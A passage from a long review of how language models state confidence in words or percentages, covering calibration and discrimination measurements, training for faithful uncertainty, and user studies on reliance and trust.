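People rarely give a chat assistant a list of options to choose from. In the study that collected the human ratings of hedges, Tao and colleagues tested models on three sets of short factual questions without options. A small program trained to convert hedges into numbers scored the wording. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUC |
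|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted hedges | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Requested hedges | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Percentages | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, percentages were clearly better than requested hedges at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUC), but the hedges were better calibrated. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference in AUC. The advantage in AUC matters more to a developer, because a conversion table can correct calibration but not AUC.

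SimpleQA is much harder, and GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of it right. The AUC counts a refusal such as "I don't know" as zero confidence, which may explain why even unprompted hedges scored 0.76 on SimpleQA. The ECE leaves refusals out.

These results favour percentages more than the 80-model study does. The judge in that study may have added knowledge of its own, whereas the small converter probably knows few of the answers. But the questions, prompts and most of the models also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge's knowledge explains the difference.

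### Unprompted hedges

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied only hedges that models added without being asked how confident they were. They asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

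The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered most of the rest as if nothing were missing. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, with rates ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

A hedge did mean something when it appeared. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones well, and the AUC was only 0.56. If $h_w$ is the share of wrong answers with a hedge and $h_r$ is the share of right answers with one, a signal with only two levels has

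$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_w - h_r}{2}.$$

The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.57. The published figure is slightly different because it uses three levels of certainty. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUC would have been only 0.62. Hedges would have to appear on far more of the wrong answers to be useful as a warning.

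The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but treated "likely" as a plain statement, so some of the 75.3% counted as having no hedge may have included a mild warning. The incomplete questions do not explain the result, because 78% of the wrong answers to complete questions also had no hedge. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The study did not test any commercial models.

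Asking for hedges helps somewhat. In the table for GPT-5 mini, it raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10 on all three sets of questions.

### Turning phrases into scores

Researchers score verbal confidence statements in four steps:

1. They mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They find the phrase that expresses confidence, or have a model find it.
3. They convert the phrase into a number.
4. They calculate ECE and AUC from the numbers and the marks.

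The third step can decide the result. Suppose an assistant says "very likely" with 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and "likely" with 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The ECE depends on which scale the researcher uses:

| Scale | "Very likely" | "Likely" | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human reading | 85% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Midpoints of the IPCC's ranges | 95% | 83% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
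| The assistant's own record | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0.63 |

The assistant looks badly overconfident on the IPCC's scale but perfectly calibrated on a scale fitted to its own record. The AUC is the same under both because "very likely" ranks above "likely" on every scale.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models rated their confidence by choosing one of several classes, and the researchers took the midpoint of each class as its value. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.27. When the researchers fitted the values to the models' accuracy on separate questions, the ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The ratings still distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

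A fitted scale corrects the number that a program uses, but the user still sees the model's original phrase. If answers marked "very likely" are right 75% of the time, the developer has to show the user "75%" or replace the phrase with a weaker one.

A model that scores hedges also has its own scale, which its prompt may partly set. In the 80-model study, the judge's prompt included an example reply with "I think" and a score of 0.8, although people read "I think it's" as about 63%. Another example, which began "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", had a score of 0.6, and one that named "either the first or second episode" of a television series had 0.5. Someone else could reasonably rank the last two in the opposite order, which would change the AUC as well as the ECE.

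The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. When Tao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a different prompt, its typical error in scoring hedged sentences rose from about 14 points to 17. Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences expressed high confidence, so the test is weakest on confident answers, where errors matter most to users.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A fitted scale is useful only if the model uses a phrase in the same way on new questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked the models to hedge when uncertain, then sampled further answers and calculated, for each phrase, the average share that did not contradict the original answer. This measures the model's consistency, not whether its answers were right.

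They then used each phrase's average to predict consistency on other questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. A scale fitted to trivia questions could therefore be badly wrong for medical ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its averages for different phrases were so close together that a single number for all of them would have predicted almost as well. Even if each phrase had a stable meaning, it was of little use because it meant nearly the same as the others.

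Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this agreement came from answers with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88 with unhedged answers included and 0.27 without them. In such a model, whether an answer has a hedge is more informative than whether the hedge is "likely" or "probably".

### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran's study tested whether stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence in the answer. The rating was either a number from 0 to 100 or one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each shown with its range of probabilities. Later, the model saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The confidence request did not mention this choice.

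Kumaran calculated two AUCs from the same ratings. One measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separated the answers the model later gave from those it withheld. In models that answered without reasoning, the AUC for correctness was about as low for phrases (0.53 to 0.65) as for numbers. Across all the tests of phrases and numbers, the AUC for the later decision averaged 0.16 higher than the AUC for correctness. For token probabilities, the two AUCs were about the same.

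This difference could arise even if the ratings are honest estimates. If a model withholds every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings will perfectly predict whether it answers. They will predict correctness less well, because some highly rated answers will still be wrong.

Kumaran tested whether the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness by removing the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. If they were, the remainder should have been noise. For phrases, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (median AUC of 0.64 across eight tests), but not which answers were right (median AUC of 0.49).

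The argument assumes that token probabilities contain nearly all the information about correctness that the ratings contain. This is plausible for models that answer without reasoning, where token probabilities were the best guide to correctness, but less so for reasoning models, where phrases did better than token probabilities in four of seven tests. Ratings from reasoning models also predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, but the evidence that they contain something unrelated to correctness is weaker.

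The pattern was similar for phrases and numbers, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The phrases came with probability ranges, which makes them closer to numbers than hedges in ordinary replies are. In both forms, high confidence was a better sign that a model would give its answer to a user than that the answer was right.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In the 80-model study, Tao and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question from models in the Qwen3 family. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, agreement had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUC of 0.82. Percentages had an ECE of 0.23 and an AUC of 0.69, and hedges had 0.22 and 0.71. The improvement requires generating eleven answers instead of one.

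The advantage may not show up in the ECE. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, can be split into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

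Here $a$ is the overall fraction of answers that are correct, and every answer in a group has the same confidence. Reliability error measures miscalibration, as ECE does. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between groups.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the calibrated assistant and the one that always said "70%" both have a reliability error of zero. The calibrated assistant has a resolution of 0.02, which lowers its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. The other assistant has a resolution of zero.

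*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable difference in calibration between its confidence signals. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement in the model's behaviour. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two signals were measured on partly different questions.

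A confidence score can have a high AUC even if it ignores the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that depended only on how hard each question was, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83. Such a score could help a user decide whether to check an answer, but not choose between two answers to the same question, because both would get the same score. The paper also tested ten ways of estimating real models' confidence, including asking the model for it, and most had difficulty distinguishing answers with different meanings.

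### Whether training helps

Training can make a model's confidence statements match the consistency of its answers much more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, measured how often they contradicted one another, added hedges that matched the result, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

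The researchers compared how decisive each claim sounded with how consistent the model's answers were, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim's score is 1 minus the gap between the two. They averaged the scores within each of ten levels of consistency, then across the levels, so that a model could not score well by always sounding certain. A final score of 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

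These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, a small open model, on PopQA:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase after the answer | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase within the answer | 0.78 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 |

A different list of phrases raised the score for phrases within the answer from 0.78 to 0.80, so the choice of words made little difference. The small lead for numbers is weak evidence in their favour, because the model did not write the number in its reply. An extra component calculated it from the model's internal state. The number also needed no judge to convert it, which removed one source of error.

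The trained model's phrases for very low confidence can mislead readers. About a third of its answers to PopQA used "impossible". Low confidence was appropriate, since the model got only 22% of these questions right. But if it replies that "it is impossible" that a certain person directed a film, a reader will think it has ruled that person out, when the name is its best guess. A name followed by "5% confident" is clearer, and "I don't know" may be better still.

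Prompting requires fewer resources than training but seems to achieve less. MetaFaith (Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to reflect on its confidence as it answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes MetaFaith's improvement over ordinary prompts as slight, though that paper proposes a rival method.

Neither method teaches a model which of its consistent answers are wrong, because that requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. In 2024, Chaudhry and colleagues used such answers to train models to choose phrases that matched the estimated chance of being right, and Band and colleagues did something similar for longer texts with several claims. Tao and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hedged answers improved both its calibration and its discrimination.

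Training a model to state its confidence accurately does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its consistency as confidence. The preregistered version failed, and the researchers got the method to work only afterwards. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal state can contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. Simple classifiers that read the internal state predicted correctness with AUCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. A developer with access to that state could therefore calculate confidence separately and show it as a phrase or a percentage.

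## Telling right answers from wrong ones, and relying on them accordingly

Two or three well-placed phrases can separate right answers from wrong ones almost as well as percentages can. In experiments, the choice between words and numbers mattered less than whether the assistant expressed doubt about the answers it got wrong and whether readers had a way to check the answers. Most of these experiments tested only words or only numbers. One showed percentages, labels and sentences with the same chat answers, but it measured how accurate people thought the answers were and did not ask people to act on them.

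### What coarse words cost

In the earlier example of 100 answers, five percentages gave an AUC of 0.69. Suppose the assistant used three phrases instead: "not sure" for groups 1 and 2, "fairly sure" for group 3 and "sure" for groups 4 and 5. Some right and wrong answers that had different percentages would now have the same phrase. Of the 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one would have the stronger phrase in 1,068, and both would have the same phrase in 684. Counting each tie as half, the AUC would be (1,068 + 342) / 2,100, or 0.67.

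The table compares this with other ways of dividing the groups. It also shows how many minutes a user would lose over the 100 answers by following the check-or-act rule, if a check takes two minutes and a mistake wastes either 10 or 15. The user in the calculation knows how often answers with each phrase are right.

| Confidence levels | AUC | Minutes lost (10-minute mistakes) | Minutes lost (15-minute mistakes) |
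|---|---|---|---|
| Five percentages | 0.69 | 180 | 190 |
| Three phrases (groups 1–2, 3, 4–5) | 0.67 | 180 | 200 |
| Two phrases (groups 1–3, 4–5) | 0.64 | 180 | 200 |
| Two phrases (groups 1–2, 3–5) | 0.64 | 200 | 200 |
| Two phrases (group 1, groups 2–5) | 0.60 | 200 | 200 |
| One phrase for everything | 0.50 | 200 | 200 |

Going from one phrase to two raises the AUC by up to 0.14, and going from two phrases to five percentages adds only another 0.05. An assistant that used five phrases in an agreed order would have the same AUC as one that used the five percentages.

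The position of the boundary between phrases can matter more than the number of phrases. Two of the pairs in the table have an AUC of 0.64, but only one saves the user any time. In that pair, the stronger phrase covers groups 4 and 5, so the boundary matches the user's 80% threshold and the user makes the same choices as with percentages. In the other pair, the stronger phrase also covers group 3, and answers with that phrase are right exactly 80% of the time. Acting on them takes as much time on average as checking them, so the user might as well check everything.

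A user who loses 15 minutes to a mistake has a threshold of about 87%. Only the percentages identify group 5, the one group above that threshold, and they save this user 10 minutes. A finer scale therefore has the advantage of suiting users with different thresholds.

The percentages models actually give may have less of an advantage than this, because models tend to give the same few high, round numbers. An assistant that says either "90%" or "95%" about nearly everything has only two confidence levels in practice.

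### What readers can tell from the answer alone

Leaving out confidence statements seems to do much more harm than rounding them. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now outdated, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, without any added confidence statement. Their estimates were only slightly better than guessing:

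| Model and type of question | AUC, token probabilities | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers' AUC was 0.14 to 0.19 lower than that of the token probabilities, whereas rounding five percentages to three phrases lowered AUC by 0.02 in the example. The comparison is loose because the example is invented and the experiment used unusually hard questions, which the researchers had chosen to cover all levels of model confidence. The models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should first make sure users receive a usable confidence statement, and only then consider how fine its scale is.

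In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that included "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", assigned without regard to the model's confidence. Stronger phrases raised readers' estimates for all three models but could not help readers identify the wrong answers. Readers' AUC averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and the phrase.

To estimate the effect of well-matched phrases, the researchers set two cut-offs on the model's token probability and kept only the judgements in which the phrase matched that probability: "not sure" below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" between the two and "sure" above the higher one. In these judgements, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had. The evidence for this improvement was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2. The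 gap between readers and token probabilities narrowed but did not close.

This is a simulation, because nobody in the study used an assistant whose phrases were consistently well matched. Each question appeared with each phrase about equally often, so the selection kept only about a third of the judgements. People who had seen a long run of accurate phrases might have paid more attention to them, so the simulation may understate the benefit. Participants also saw no percentages, so the study did not test whether "46%" would have helped them more than "not sure".

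### When a warning can change the answer

Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model, and those who saw PaLM 2's were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

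The arithmetic of multiple choice helps explain why well-matched phrases did not make these answers more accurate. Suppose a model's answer to a question with four options has a probability $p$ of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject and rejects that answer has to pick one of the other three at random, which succeeds with probability $(1-p)/3$. Rejecting the model's answer is better only if

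$$\frac{1-p}{3} > p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1}{4}.$$

But the model has chosen the option it rates most probable, and the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot be below 25%. If the model is calibrated, this reader should always accept its answer, however unsure the model is. Perfectly accurate percentages would not have improved the reader's score either.

A warning has more effect when a question can only be answered "yes" or "no", because the reader should switch to the other answer whenever the model's answer is less than 50% likely to be right. It also has more effect when the reader can look up the answer, and is useful whenever it prompts a check worth the time. An experiment without yes-or-no questions or a way to look up answers cannot show whether confidence statements help people in ordinary use, where they can usually search the web.

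### Hedges that prompt people to check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a study that asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. A group of 290 saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and could also follow links or search the web. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

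One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and the other in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group answered the questions without the AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% |
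| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The group without the AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

The hedges seem to have improved accuracy by sending people to other sources, where they could check the answers. The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers at random, so their expected AUC for identifying wrong answers was 0.5. People in the first-person group said they had used the AI's answer 57% of the time when it was hedged and 73% of the time when it was not. They reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

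In an unplanned additional analysis, the researchers looked at right and wrong answers separately. People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time, so roughly half of this agreement might have occurred anyway. The next table shows how often the two groups that saw hedges accepted the AI's answers.

| Type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
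|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89% | 48% |
| General group, unhedged | 95% | 67% |
| General group, hedged | 83% | 52% |

Hedges reduced overreliance, but they also led people to reject some right answers. Which effect is larger depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it is right on a share $a$ of its answers. Adding a general hedge at random would change users' accuracy by

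$$-11.7a + 15.2(1-a)$$

percentage points, going by the unrounded figures. At 50%, as in the experiment, the hedge improves accuracy by nearly 2 points. The benefit disappears when the assistant is right about 57% of the time, and at 90% the hedge lowers accuracy by 9 points. For first-person hedges, the benefit disappears at about 74%. These figures are rough, because they come from an unplanned analysis of a few answers per person. They also assume that users of a more accurate assistant would react to hedges in the same way. Still, an experiment with an assistant that is wrong half the time probably makes indiscriminate hedging look better than it would be in practice.

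The first-person group was also more accurate on unhedged answers (74%) than the group that saw no hedges (64%). Its accuracy on hedged answers was only slightly higher, at 76%, and the difference could be due to chance. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, or that group may have been better at the task.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI hedges mainly on its mistakes. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person cannot see which piece the AI has taken. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom watched the recordings and took the role of the person giving instructions. After each move, they said whether they would accept it, undo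 it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points |
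| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own confidence | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 points |
| Original message, with the puzzle board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare the piece it described with the one they had asked for. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. The extra gain from the hedges is less certain than the gain from the description, because the increase in the difference between right and wrong moves remained significant under one correction for multiple comparisons but not under a stricter one.

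No real assistant could place hedges this way, since it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. Even so, the hedges missed about half of the mistakes. By the earlier formula for a signal with two levels, their AUC was about 0.75, similar to that of the strongest models' stated confidence on factual questions. Unlike these hedges, which never appeared on a right move, a real model would also hedge on some right answers.

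The fourth version was more realistic. The researchers had asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and they added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. This rule hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. On these moves, the AI's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, which means it distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance.

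People still heeded the misplaced hedges, accepting 49% of the right moves that had one, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on a model's own confidence can do more harm than good. The averages suggest this, since the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves fell from 22 points with descriptions alone to 10 points with these hedges added. However, a drop that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). The study gives clearer evidence that these hedges worked much less well than hedges placed only on mistakes.

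The paper also cites Kim and colleagues as finding that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Kim and colleagues did find this when they compared hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but the group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges.

Participants in the puzzle study judged recordings and only said what they would do. In a live exchange, they could have asked the AI a question and learned from its reply. The study tested only verbal statements of confidence, so it shows that placing doubts accurately matters, but not whether "30%" would have worked better than a hedge.

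### Percentages and decisions

Researchers were testing numeric confidence before chatbots became common. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which an AI gave people recommendations and showed its confidence in each one. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. They also found the low-confidence cases hard, so they had little knowledge to add. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions for Steyvers and colleagues had the same problem when confidence was expressed in phrases.

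Other early results were more favourable. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions better when they were shown a system's numeric confidence. Stated confidence may matter less once users have some experience of a system. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, which Poelitz and colleagues summarise, stated confidence influenced whether people believed a model was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its predictions.

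*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports a newer test with a language model that closely followed the design of Kim and colleagues. As in that study, participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. They could also follow links or search the web. One group of 48 saw answers from GPT-4o mini with no indication of uncertainty. Another 48 saw the same answers with the model's own score from 0 to 100%, drawn as a bar whose red part showed the model's uncertainty.

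| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

People given the score did slightly worse on every measure, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each group made 192 judgements of wrong answers, which by a standard calculation is enough to reliably detect only differences in acceptance of about 14 percentage points or more. Repeated judgements by the same person could raise that threshold.

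The score may have helped people decide when to search. People who saw it reported searching the internet for 40% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, a significant difference. The group without a score also reported more searches for wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. The extra searching did not lead to more accurate final answers.

The quality of the scores could explain the result. The researchers wanted to reflect how current models behave, so they did not select answers for which the score was a good guide. They suggest that the model's overconfidence may have limited the benefit. A high percentage beside a wrong answer gives the user no reason to check it, and a vague phrase expressing the same confidence would not have given one either.

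### Words and percentages with the same chat answers

Warren and colleagues directly compared verbal and numeric confidence statements. In their study, one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. About 4,100 of the 5,151 participants saw a statement of high or low confidence, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

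| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

Stating high confidence therefore raised ratings about as much as being right did. This effect did not clearly differ between percentages, labels and sentences, or between right and wrong answers.

This does not show that the forms are equivalent. If the groups were about the same size, the effect of high rather than low confidence could have differed between two forms by as much as 0.16 points, which is as large as the average effect, without the difference being statistically significant. The test might therefore have missed a difference even if percentages influenced readers twice as much as labels, or hardly at all.

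The confidence statements were also deliberately uninformative, since high and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers. If every right answer had instead come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the average ratings of right and wrong answers would have differed by about 0.3 points, assuming the two effects simply add up. Given how widely the ratings varied, that corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.59, compared with about 0.55 without help from the confidence statements.

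This gain is very small, given that the statements would have had a perfect AUC of 1. Part of the reason is that each person rated only one answer, so differences in how generously people use a five-point scale obscure the difference between right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating an AUC for each participant across 40 answers.

Another part of the reason may be that people could judge the answer itself. Phrases had a much larger effect in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where players could not see the answers. People who can read a full explanation may pay little attention to a small label underneath it, whatever its form.

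In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users in the United States, Warren and colleagues found that looking up more information online was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. An unrequested confidence statement would reach people who would never ask for one, but the experiment did not measure whether such statements changed what participants looked up.

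### Evidence from lotteries

In the lottery experiments that Wallsten and Budescu reviewed, people made about equally good decisions on average whether the odds were given in words or numbers. These experiments compare the two forms more cleanly than most work on chatbots, because the stated odds were accurate and both forms described the same chances. They suggest that if users treated an assistant's confidence like the odds of a lottery, the choice between words and numbers would make little difference to their decisions on average.

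Users of an assistant have to combine its stated confidence with their own knowledge, the quality of its reasoning and the accuracy of its past answers. They might then give a phrase and a percentage different weight, even if they would place the same bet on either one alone.

Lottery experiments also cannot show whether people recognise mistakes. Bodenberger and Thommes found that people responded more cautiously to "likely" when it described lottery tickets. If the same happened in chat, people would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and might be no better at telling them apart.

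### What separate studies cannot show

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. In a very similar experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a numeric score was followed by a 4-point fall in accuracy, which could be due to chance. A reader comparing the two could conclude that words work better than numbers.

But the studies differed in more than the form of the confidence statement. In one, hedges were placed at random on half of the answers, always expressed doubt, and were the first thing people read. In the other, every answer had a score from the model, shown in a separate bar, which could be high enough to reassure people or low enough to warn them. The studies also used answers from different systems and participants from different recruitment services. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

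In the puzzle study, two sets of hedges used the same wording but were on different moves. Because of this, the difference between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 37 points with one set and 10 with the other.

The studies also differed in whether they measured estimates of probability, final answers, intended actions or ratings of accuracy. A form of confidence statement that did better in a study of estimates would not necessarily do better in a study of decisions.

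A direct test would compare verbal and numeric statements using the same answers, confidence scores and number of levels, and would let participants spend time checking the answers. The researchers would record how often participants accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Another group could receive a finer set of percentages to test whether people use the extra detail.

Such a study would have to be large. Reliably detecting a difference between accepting 50% and 55% of wrong answers takes about 1,570 judgements of wrong answers in each group, even if every judgement is independent. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, each group would need to judge about 15,700 answers in total. Making half of the answers wrong, as several of these experiments did, reduces this to about 3,100, but people may then learn to distrust the assistant more than they would in ordinary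 use.

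## Effects on perceived trustworthiness

People who saw a percentage beside a chat answer trusted the chatbot very slightly less than people who saw a "high" or "low" confidence label. The difference disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. In research on human advisers and official statistics, numbers produce more trust than words, but often because the words tested are vague or suggest self-doubt.

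Higher trust is not always better. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the source, from trust, which the audience gives. Ratings measure only how trustworthy a source seems, so a format that raises them may have informed people well or merely reassured them.

### Labels and percentages on chat answers

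Warren and colleagues ran their experiment with 5,151 people in June 2025. Each participant looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds, with one of six displays:

- no extra information
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

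Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. Ratings were highest with the labels and lowest with the percentages. The table gives the significant differences as $d$, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Higher initial trust | Lower initial trust | Difference ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | Percentage | 0.13 |
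| Source icons | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | 0.08 |
| Gardening | Mathematics | 0.11 |
| Mathematics | Medicine | 0.15 |
| Gardening | Medicine | 0.25 |

A difference of 0.13 is hard to notice. A randomly chosen person from the label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the percentage group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no extra information, so the experiment does not show that percentages reduce trust or that labels increase it.

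Trust was the only one of four initial ratings that clearly differed between labels and percentages. This difference (p = 0.033) would not remain significant after a further correction for testing four ratings.

Visual design affected one rating about as much as replacing words with a number affected another. The labels and the chat bubbles both used the words "high" or "low", but people had a better overall impression of the chatbot with the labels ($d$ = 0.13).

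Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages, but percentages later drew the least trust. The two results are compatible, since someone can want a precise figure and then trust the chatbot less because the figure is only 30%.

### Trust after the answer is known

On the next screen, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right and rated their trust in it again. The display they had seen no longer significantly affected their trust. Correctness now had a very large effect ($d$ = 1.94, compared with 0.08 before they learned the result).

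Average trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 out of 5 among people who saw a right answer and 1.76 among those who saw a wrong one. The display again made no significant difference.

Wrong answers reduced trust most when the chatbot had expressed high confidence. If the groups were about the same size, the published statistics imply that trust fell about 0.25 points more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after one given with low confidence, but rose only about 0.06 points less after a right answer given with high confidence. There was no clear evidence that the change in trust depended on whether the chatbot expressed its confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence.

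The fall in trust was probably larger in part because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable. Someone whose trust drops from 4 to 2 has lost more than someone whose trust drops from 3.8 to 2, but both end up trusting the chatbot equally. The larger fall therefore doesn't prove that people ended up trusting a confidently wrong chatbot less than a hesitant one.

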